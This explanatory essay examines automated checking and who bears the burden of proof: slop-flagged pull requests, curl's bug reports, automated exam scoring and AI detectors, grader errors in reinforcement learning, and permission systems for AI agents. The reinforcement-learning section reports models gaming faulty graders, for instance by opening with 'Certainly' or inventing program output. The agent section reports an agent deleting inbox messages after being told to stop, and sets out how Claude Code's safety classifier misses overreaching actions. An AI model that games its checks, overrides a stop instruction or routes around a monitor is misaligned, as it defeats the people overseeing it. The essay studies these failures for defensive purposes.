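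Refusing all outside contributions protects maintainers more reliably than requiring contributors to supply evidence, but it leaves an outsider with a correct, well-tested fix no way to get it considered. A limit on how many requests each contributor can have open seems a better first step, because it restrains someone who sends thirty patches in a day and barely affects someone who sends one.

### What 1,786 flagged requests can show

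Maintainers who reject pull requests without a full review will turn away some good ones. The best available evidence on how maintainers use this power comes from Raskin and colleagues, who searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose labels or titles included words such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

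Maintainers merged 11 of them, or 0.6 percent. For those that closed without merging, the median time to closure was about six hours. Maintainers sometimes gave several reasons for a closure or label, and often none. The ten most common entries, leaving out the reasons that bots gave, were:

| Reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
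| The change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-written | 117 | 79 |
| The change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |

Two very busy Python projects, Transformers and Click, account for 42 percent of the requests and more than three quarters of the silent closures. The 117 requests that simply looked AI-written come from a wider group of projects, and the maintainers named no fault in the code.

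None of this shows how many rejections were mistaken, because nobody established which of the rejected requests were sound. The 0.6 percent also can't fairly be compared with the 85 percent that maintainers merged before AI, because the researchers selected requests that maintainers had already condemned, which were unlikely to be merged.

Authors protested in only 4.1 percent of cases, which Raskin and colleagues take as partial reassurance that maintainers were identifying AI content correctly. This reassurance is weak because some authors never look at a request again after opening it, and a newcomer may think it pointless to argue with someone who has just called their work slop. Those who did protest may also have been wrong.

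At least some of the rejected work appears to have been useful. In 12 cases, maintainers closed a request because another had incorporated all or part of its changes. Another 76 requests duplicated ones that were already open, so their rejection doesn't indicate whether the code worked.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked at a broader set of requests written by AI coding agents. Maintainers had merged 63 percent of the 9,799 that drew human comments, which supports the survey's finding that AI authorship alone seldom rules a change out. The researchers then read 353 of the rejected requests closely:

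- 35.7 percent had failed technically, for instance by breaking tests;
- 31.2 percent had closed for reasons of workflow, such as duplication or inactivity;
- 33.1 percent left no visible reason.

A rejection is poor evidence that the code was bad, so measuring a coding agent by its rejection rate will overstate its errors.

The choice of rule depends heavily on the missing number, the share of slop-labelled requests that are sound. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour. If 5 percent of these requests are sound, maintainers would spend ten hours reviewing for each sound change they recovered. If 20 percent are, they would spend two and a half. Ten hours is far too long for a corrected typo, but it could be worthwhile for a fix to a bug that loses people's data.

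Projects also lose contributors when they mistakenly reject their work. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30 percent of would-be contributors whose requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them. They also cite an analysis of 294 repositories, which found that projects merged work from one-time contributors at a rate 18 percent lower than would otherwise have been expected. This is probably because newcomers are sending worse code and maintainers have also become more suspicious of them.

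A project can reduce the harm from its mistakes without reviewing every submission. When an automated program closes a request at Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, it invites the contributor to resubmit if the closure was an error. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has asked suspected AI users to include a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change. Someone with a sound patch can do either in a few minutes. A determined spammer can too, but many people who send slop never come back, and the maintainer needs to look again only at requests from those who do.

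### curl's bug reports in numbers

Ignoring a valid security report is usually riskier than closing a good pull request, so curl's team kept checking reports in 2025 even though few were genuine, and its records document the work this took.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's lead developer wrote that each report engaged three or four of the team's seven members, for 30 minutes to three hours each. One report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. Dividing by the share of reports that the team confirmed gives the cost of finding one vulnerability:

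| Share confirmed | Reports per vulnerability | Person-hours per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 7 | 10 to 80 |
| 5% | 20 | 30 to 240 |

By July 2025, the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities had fallen from about 15 percent to about 5 percent, so the time spent per real vulnerability had tripled even if each report took no longer to check. In one week that month, curl received eight reports, which at these rates would have taken 12 to 96 person-hours to check and contained, on average, less than half a vulnerability. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and a single difficult report could take all three.

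The team tried to shift some of this burden back to reporters. According to OSnews, Stenberg announced in 2025 that everyone reporting a flaw must say whether they had used AI, and that those who had could expect follow-up questions. The team would also instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Bans achieved little, since a banned user could open a new account. People suggested charging a fee that curl would refund for proper reports. Stenberg thought this was hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that received the reports, had a way to collect the fee.

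Since 2019 curl had paid more than $90,000 in rewards for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. Reporters could seek a reward at almost no risk to themselves, and AI had made trying take very little effort. The project stopped the payments on January 31, 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced. It also moved its reports to GitHub, which proved to be a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026).

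Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the team was again confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports, and that almost every report involved AI. The models were improving around the time the bounty ended, and when Stenberg informally asked other projects, maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many others reported the same trend. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who were guessing for money, but the curl figures can't separate that effect from better tools.

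AI-assisted reports to curl improved too quickly for a rule based on who or what wrote a report to remain sound. When Stenberg introduced the AI question in 2025, he said he had not seen a single valid security report made with AI help. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) reports that by the time the bounty ended, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have looked well supported when he introduced the question, but within months it would have turned away useful work.

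Although the reports had improved, they were arriving in April at about twice the 2025 rate. If each took as long to check as before, the total checking time doubled, even though the time per vulnerability fell by two thirds. The curl team also has to fix every flaw it confirms. Stenberg predicted in April that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81, as many as were found through the bounty between 2019 and mid-2025.

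### When the evidence is good but the claim is too strong

The curl team upheld one of the five flaws that Mythos had labeled "confirmed" (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). It also upheld five of the 45 reported in November 2026 by OSS-Scanner, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* as an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. Across both scans, the team upheld six of 50 claims as vulnerabilities, or 12 percent.

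That figure makes the scanner look worse than it was. Including 36 ordinary bugs, 41 of the 45 findings in the November batch identified something that needed fixing. At the 2025 checking times, the batch would have taken 13.5 to 108 person-hours to check per vulnerability, but only about 1.6 to 13 per real problem of either kind. Three of the other four findings were not bugs, and the fourth suggested a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

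The team had also raised its standard. It now classes more unlikely or trivial problems as plain bugs, where it might once have called them low-severity vulnerabilities. That change alone would have lowered the confirmed share, even if the reports had been as good as those in the spring. Such rates can be compared fairly over time only if the project has kept its definition of a vulnerability fixed.

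Each finding came with a reproducer. Reproducers used to be hard for reporters to produce, and Stenberg says they now take "just a prompt or two". Requiring one no longer tests how much effort a reporter has made, but it still makes the claim easier to check, so a project might as well ask everybody for one.

Other kinds of evidence add to the maintainers' work. AI-written reports often run to hundreds of repetitive lines, all of which the team has to read. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks reporters to explain the issue briefly in their own words and treats the few extra minutes this takes as their responsibility. This burden is sensible because a person who understands a flaw can summarise it in a paragraph, and failure to do so usefully warns the maintainers that the reporter may not understand it.

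A reproducer shows that curl misbehaves, but not that the misbehaviour matters to anyone. Many recent reports depend on strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg intends to refuse more of these reports on the grounds that the faults don't hurt any users or existing applications. In effect, a reporter now has to show both that a fault exists and that it could plausibly harm someone.

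Stenberg estimates that curl's library runs in thirty billion installations, and most of the people who use it never tell the project. A reporter may be unable to find a program that a bug affects, and the team can't be sure that none exists. If the reporter bears the burden of proof, curl will sometimes withhold a security warning that a few users needed. It will usually still fix the bug, but those users may not know to install the new version quickly.

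## Automated grading of people and of models

An exam score counts as soon as the examiner issues it, unlike a software patch, which has no effect until a maintainer merges it. If a computer gives a pupil a failing mark, the pupil may have to take a remedial class unless somebody contests the mark. Developers grade AI models in a similar way during training. A program scores each answer, and the score immediately affects what the model learns. In both cases the disputed output is the score, which stands unless someone refutes it, though a model in training cannot appeal as a pupil can.

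### How Texas marks essays

Texas has used an automated scoring engine for most written answers in its STAAR school exams since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how it works. The engine learns from trial answers that people have marked, and the agency requires it to agree with human markers as often as they agree with each other. It then scores every answer written in English. At least a quarter of the answers go to human markers. The engine also passes on answers that it scored with low confidence, often because they fall between two marks, and answers with unusual features such as copied text or unfamiliar vocabulary. If a person marks an answer, that score replaces the engine's.

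In Texas, a parent who doubts a test score has to ask the school district to request that a person re-mark the test. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* says the state charges the district $50 if the score does not improve. One explanation, reported in the San Antonio Report, is that the fee stops districts from sending every test back.

The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the district sent back 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35 percent of them received higher scores. At $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the district would have owed about $176,000, or $93 for every score that did. At one high school, rescoring moved seven pupils from failing to passing in English, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. The principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would have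 risked the $50 themselves.

Some districts got less for their money. The Dallas Express reports that one paid more than $200,000 for re-marks that "slightly improved" its results. At $50 each, that is at least 4,000 re-marks that did not raise a score.

### What a re-mark proves

By the end of July 2025, Texas districts had sent back about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and 28 percent of those scores had changed. The state stresses that the changed scores are only about 0.2 percent of all tests, while critics stress the 28 percent. Neither figure is the engine's error rate, because districts choose the tests that look wrong and nobody re-marks most of the others.

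A re-mark can raise a score but not lower it, which also biases the result. Suppose the engine and a human marker disagree on 30 percent of essays, and each is equally likely to give the higher mark. Re-marks would then raise 15 percent of scores even if the engine were exactly as accurate as the human. This bias can't easily explain the results for the youngest pupils. Dallas sent back about 450 third-grade tests, and 85 percent of the scores rose, nearly 40 percent of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Careful selection by the district could account for some of that, but gaps of four points are too large to be borderline judgements.

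In 2024, a group of Texas school districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on tests with automated scoring. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals placed the burden of proof on the districts and ruled that they had not met it. The court held that only expert evidence could show that automated scoring was unreliable. The state had called several testing experts, while the districts had called none. The court said that having humans re-mark answers showed whether the scoring engine and a human agreed, but "not necessarily which one was" right.

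That is a fair point about any single essay, but a large and lopsided set of disagreements is still a reason to investigate. The districts had asked for statewide data on re-marks and scores, which the state and its contractor held. The majority refused to delay the case for this, partly because it would have meant gathering millions of scores. A dissenting judge would have allowed some disclosure. The districts therefore had the same difficulty as the sub-postmasters, who needed the other side's records to raise a serious doubt. The court was deciding whether the education commissioner had acted lawfully, so its ruling doesn't establish that the scores were accurate.

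Since December 2025, human markers in Texas have automatically rescored a pupil's English essay when the pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A new law requires this only from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The rule puts human checks where a small error matters most, and it protects pupils whose parents would never have appealed. It does not help a pupil whose essay deserved six points and got none if that error left the pupil more than one point short of the next level.

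Appeals also don't correct errors that nobody suspects. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2026 an annual review by the agency's experts raised scores on short typed answers, which improved the ratings of nine campuses and five districts. The scoring engine had not marked any of those answers, so automated essay scoring is not the only source of mistakes.

### The Massachusetts error

In the summer of 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that three pupils' essays did not match their scores on the state's MCAS exams. Two scores were off by a point or two. The third was a zero, and the district's assistant superintendent re-marked that essay as six out of seven. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state's contractor then traced the problem to a technical fault and rescored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts.

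People also mark 10 percent of the essays to check the AI's scores. A random sample of that size would have included about 140 of the faulty scores, scattered among 75,000 essays. If human markers and the AI ordinarily differ on even 5 percent of essays, the checkers would have had 3,750 other disagreements to look through. A sample like this is good for estimating how often the AI and people disagree, but it is much worse for finding a rare fault, and it cannot correct the scores of the 90 percent of essays that nobody rereads.

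The teacher knew the pupils and had a reason to read their essays. Massachusetts made good use of this advantage by sending districts preliminary results and giving them time to object before finalising the scores. The contractor looked for a common cause instead of correcting only three essays, so pupils who had not complained got the right scores too.

### Accusations from AI detectors

Many universities run essays through software that estimates how much of the text AI wrote. A flag can start a misconduct case, and even software that rarely flags honest work can produce many wrong accusations.

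Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that flags 80 percent of AI-written essays and only 1 percent of honest ones. The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how many students used AI:

| Essays written with AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |

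The number of guilty students changes from row to row, but the number of wrongly flagged students hardly does. A university that doesn't know how many of its students use AI therefore can't tell how likely a flagged student is to be guilty, even if the detector's maker has measured the 1 percent false positive rate perfectly.

The risk also builds up over a degree. If each honest essay had an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, a student who submitted 40 essays would have a 33 percent chance of at least one flag. The flags probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do it again. Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of honest essays by students writing in a second language, and 2 percent of these students' essays are AI-written. Of every 1,000 essays, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 AI-written essays and wrongly flag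 49 honest ones, so three quarters of the accusations would be false.

Further evidence can reduce the share of accusations that are wrong. An oral examination, or viva, tests whether students understand what they submitted. If, in the 2 percent row of the table, 70 percent of the accused students who used AI failed a viva, along with 20 percent of those who didn't, about 112 guilty students and 20 innocent ones would still be accused. The share of wrong accusations would fall from 38 percent to 15 percent. But if the university waited months and half of the innocent students failed because they had forgotten the details, the share would be 30 percent.

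### What a university has to show

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, upheld a complaint from an international student who was given a mark of zero after a detector flagged their work and they did poorly in a viva. The student said that the viva was held so long after submission that it affected their recall, and that they had used the writing aid Grammarly believing the rules allowed it (OIA, *AI and academic misconduct*, 2025).

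A university that finds a student guilty must be able to point to its evidence. In another complaint, described in the OIA's *Case Summaries*, a university found a student guilty of colluding with a tutor and misusing AI. The ombudsman considered the collusion finding reasonable but partly upheld the complaint because the university "had not shown what evidence led the panel" to its conclusion about AI.

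The OIA does not always uphold students' complaints. It rejected one from a student who had told examiners that AI helped write their dissertation but had not declared this on the form. It also found "Not Justified" a complaint from an MBA student who ran a marker's feedback through a detector and claimed that AI had written part of it. Universities that doubt a detector's results about their own staff have good reason to doubt its results about students.

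After a detector flags a student's work, a university can easily mistake innocent facts for confirmation. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem describes a student who was a non-native English speaker and told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession that AI had reworded the text. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether the detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the ombudsman has since told universities to consider this possibility and the tools' other limitations.

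One argument for putting the burden of proof on students is that they can often produce earlier drafts. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a postgraduate who supplied drafts and the correct sources for references that the university thought AI had invented, but the university still upheld the allegation. Universities can reasonably ask for drafts, but many honest students don't keep them, so a missing draft shouldn't count for much unless the university told students in advance to save their work.

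The OIA's *Casework note* says that the ombudsman still receives few complaints about AI, almost all of them from students who have faced misconduct proceedings. The low number is weak evidence that wrong accusations are rare, because students may accept a penalty to avoid a long appeal.

### When the grader trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. For mathematics, the grader may be a program that compares the final answer with a key. For code, it is often a set of tests, and for open-ended work, it may be another model.

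Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the correct attempts, the model still learns from the other. If the grader rejects both, all eight attempts get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the grader accepts a wrong attempt along with the two correct ones, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as either correct answer.

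Let a again be the share of wrong outputs that a check passes, and b the share of sound outputs that it fails. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the average advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − a − b

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that if errors are random, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Above zero the model improves, at zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse. They tested this by training a small model on 10,239 Python problems and deliberately corrupting the test results. Before training, it solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After training, averaged over five runs, it solved:

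| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A grader that accepts 70 percent of wrong answers still helps the model a little here, because training averages over thousands of scores. A check that passed 70 percent of wrong patches was worse than useless to the company deciding whether to merge them. At the same J, false acceptances harmed training somewhat more than false rejections did.

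Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also corrupted test results on Python problems, but in most runs they reversed the results for all attempts at a problem together. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the grader pushes the model the right way on 80 percent of problems and the wrong way on 20 percent, leaving 60 percent of the original push on average. With results reversed for up to 20 percent of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of its result with correct grading. It lost about two points at 30 percent and much more at 40 percent and above. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20 percent could be nearly three points.

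The same model did worse when the researchers reversed the grades of 10 percent of individual attempts instead of whole groups. Its best score was about 0.86, compared with 0.89 for whole groups and 0.90 with correct grading. When they replaced the tests with another model as grader, the best score was 0.871 with a large grader and 0.704 with a small one, though each figure comes from a single run.

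### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Random grading errors don't reward any particular bad habit, but real graders often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and gave the grader faults of this kind. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and then do the sum more or less properly, but it stopped improving early because it was already getting full marks. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracy as 64.3 percent with "Certainly", 0.6 percent with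 "python", and 85.6 percent with a correct grader.

False rejections were much less harmful, even when they were extreme. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't find a workaround like this if the grader rejects every answer in a subject, because it then has nothing to learn from.

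A grader's overall error rate can be a poor guide to the danger it poses. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted errors in only one of those directions. The second grader made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse model, apparently because it kept pushing the answers in one direction.

Gupta and Joshi report similar failures in graders that nobody had deliberately corrupted. In one study, a model trained against an AI judge ended up producing only the words "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

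Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. A program may, for instance, treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 percent were correct. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers, while an answer-checking program accepted none but rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. There are exceptions, and nearly all the training studies in the survey used models from the Qwen family, so these patterns may not hold everywhere.

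### A coding benchmark that rejected correct answers

Developers also use automatic graders to measure finished models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that a model's solution must pass. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI created the set in 2024 because the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. Three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem.

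Many faults survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems:

- 35.5 percent had tests that demanded particular details of implementation;
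- 18.8 percent had tests for features that the problem description never mentioned;
- 5.1 percent had other flaws.

One problem required a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Another problem described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked fixes for three faults.

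About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved all the others but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. Some models had an unfair advantage on the flawed problems because they had seen the original fixes during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The faulty tests therefore rejected valid solutions while accepting ones that models remembered from training, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

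An audit of failed problems finds mostly false rejections. To find false acceptances, someone has to examine solutions that passed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that deliberately built wrong solutions and found that at least one passed the tests on 28.5 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems it sampled.

### Whether one default can suit both

If a grader gives one pupil a point too many and another a point too few, the class average is still right, but the second pupil may end up in a remedial class. That pupil has a claim to a correct score however accurate the grader is on average. When a grader scores a model's attempts during training, no single attempt has such a claim, and two random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

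Letting a pupil's score stand unless someone refutes it is workable because a pupil whose score is too low has a reason to object. The re-mark should then be cheap enough for any family to request, and the examiner should check borderline cases without being asked. Pupils whose scores are too high will seldom complain, and Texas would not lower their scores if they did. Scores left too high can inflate a school's rating or hide that a pupil needs help, but most people would rather accept this than discourage appeals. Accusations of cheating need the opposite default, and a university should impose no penalty until it has shown evidence beyond the flag.

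Appeals are much less useful in training. A developer can build a rough substitute by sending rejected answers to a second grader. Gupta and Joshi report that one such system, TinyV, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6 percent to the time for each training step. But TinyV reviews only rejections, and the errors that ruin a training run are wrong answers that the grader accepts. Developers have to look for those themselves by examining high-scoring answers, especially if many start to share an odd phrase or format.

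Using a perfect grader only occasionally may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step largely rescued the models that had merely stopped improving. But they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python", and the models usually kept the rewarded habit alongside correct reasoning.

Developers can't simply choose the strictest grader either. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader wrongly rejected 49 percent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6 percent on the easiest. A model trained with such a grader would get the least help on the hardest problems, where it has the most to learn.

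People can exploit graders too. Teachers could coach pupils to write whatever a scoring engine rewards, and Texas already has its engine flag essays that mostly copy the question's source text. But a model has more chances to find exploits, because it may make thousands of attempts and learn from each score at once, whereas a pupil sits the exam once and learns the score weeks later. Closing one loophole doesn't end the problem. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers retrained AI judges to resist the tricks that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses the researchers had seen. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

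## Actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, so it can send emails, run commands, delete files and spend money. It may finish before anyone has a chance to object. Unlike a wrong school mark, which can be corrected weeks later, an email that has reached the wrong person can't be taken back. A person who successfully disputes an agent's action may therefore get only an apology.

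### Permission before the act and review after it

A person or a program can check an agent's action before or after it happens. Requiring permission beforehand is a form of "reject unless verified", and reviewing the action afterwards is a form of "accept unless refuted".

OpenAI uses the second approach when it monitors agents that other companies build on its models. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already be complete by the time monitoring finds a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

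Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works well if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits to a document and a person needs half a minute to consider each one. Approving them all beforehand takes 50 minutes. If the agent goes ahead without approval and two edits are wrong, fixing them takes 20 minutes at ten minutes each, plus the time needed to find them. But if the agent sends 100 emails and two of them reveal customers' medical details to strangers, the disclosure can't be undone.

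A fast agent can also do more damage before anyone checks its work. An agent that applies a faulty rule to one customer record per second will damage 3,600 records before an hourly review. If it asked for approval after the first ten, a reviewer would probably find the fault with little extra work.

It also matters who would be harmed. People can reasonably risk their own files to save time, but the customers in the email example never agreed to the risk.

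Developers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes, and a storage system can keep deleted files for a month. Reviewing the action afterwards is then reasonable, as long as someone does so before the time runs out.

### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system should deny access unless a rule expressly grants it.

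If a system's designer forgets to grant a permission that somebody needs, that person will complain, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, the gap may go unnoticed because ordinary users have no reason to try it. Agents make such gaps more dangerous. An agent that is blocked often tries another route, so it is more likely than an ordinary user to find one that nobody thought to forbid.

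Software outside the model has to enforce the default. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### How Claude Code decides whether to act

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It used to ask the user before running most commands. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model does most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the steps:

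1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own settings allow, but auto mode ignores settings so broad that they would let any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control, which records each change.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.
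4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same evidence again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a person.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent finds several on a shared server and tries to delete them. The attempt goes to the classifier because it is neither a harmless search nor an edit inside the project folder. The classifier should block it, because deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

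The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. This fail-safe default applies to the actions that reach the classifier and places the burden of proof on the agent.

### How often the automatic approver is wrong

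In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the unwanted ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check spares users about 780 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for most coding, but not when a single mistake could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

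The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent to the action. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) without mentioning that this could mean overwriting the project's history.

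Tests designed to exploit this weakness produce much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 scenarios that varied in how clearly the user phrased the request and how much damage the agent could do. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Real requests are probably clearer on average, but people do give vague instructions.

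Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic examples that the British company Apollo Research used to attack it fell from 12 to 7 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why people approve almost everything

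Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

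Testers refused dangerous commands 13.6 percent of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At that point about 19 in 20 dangerous commands were getting through, even though the formal rule was still "reject unless approved".

Security researchers call this decline *approval fatigue*. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

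The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But its records of real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

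Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval requests did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

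### Whether better requests help

*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement, can mislead even a person who reads every request. For example, someone might see an agent's request to read their bank records and assume there is a good reason for it.

Yan tested how people outside the software industry respond to requests to approve an AI agent's actions. 113 people supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of those that went too far. Twelve of them let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

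Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent requested approval. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Of all the unwanted actions in this group, including those that "never" rules blocked, 60 percent went ahead.

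Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, so they trusted whatever reached them. The experiment cannot confirm this, and Yan recruited some of the group later than the others. But the experiment does show that giving people more control over the rules does not necessarily make them safer.

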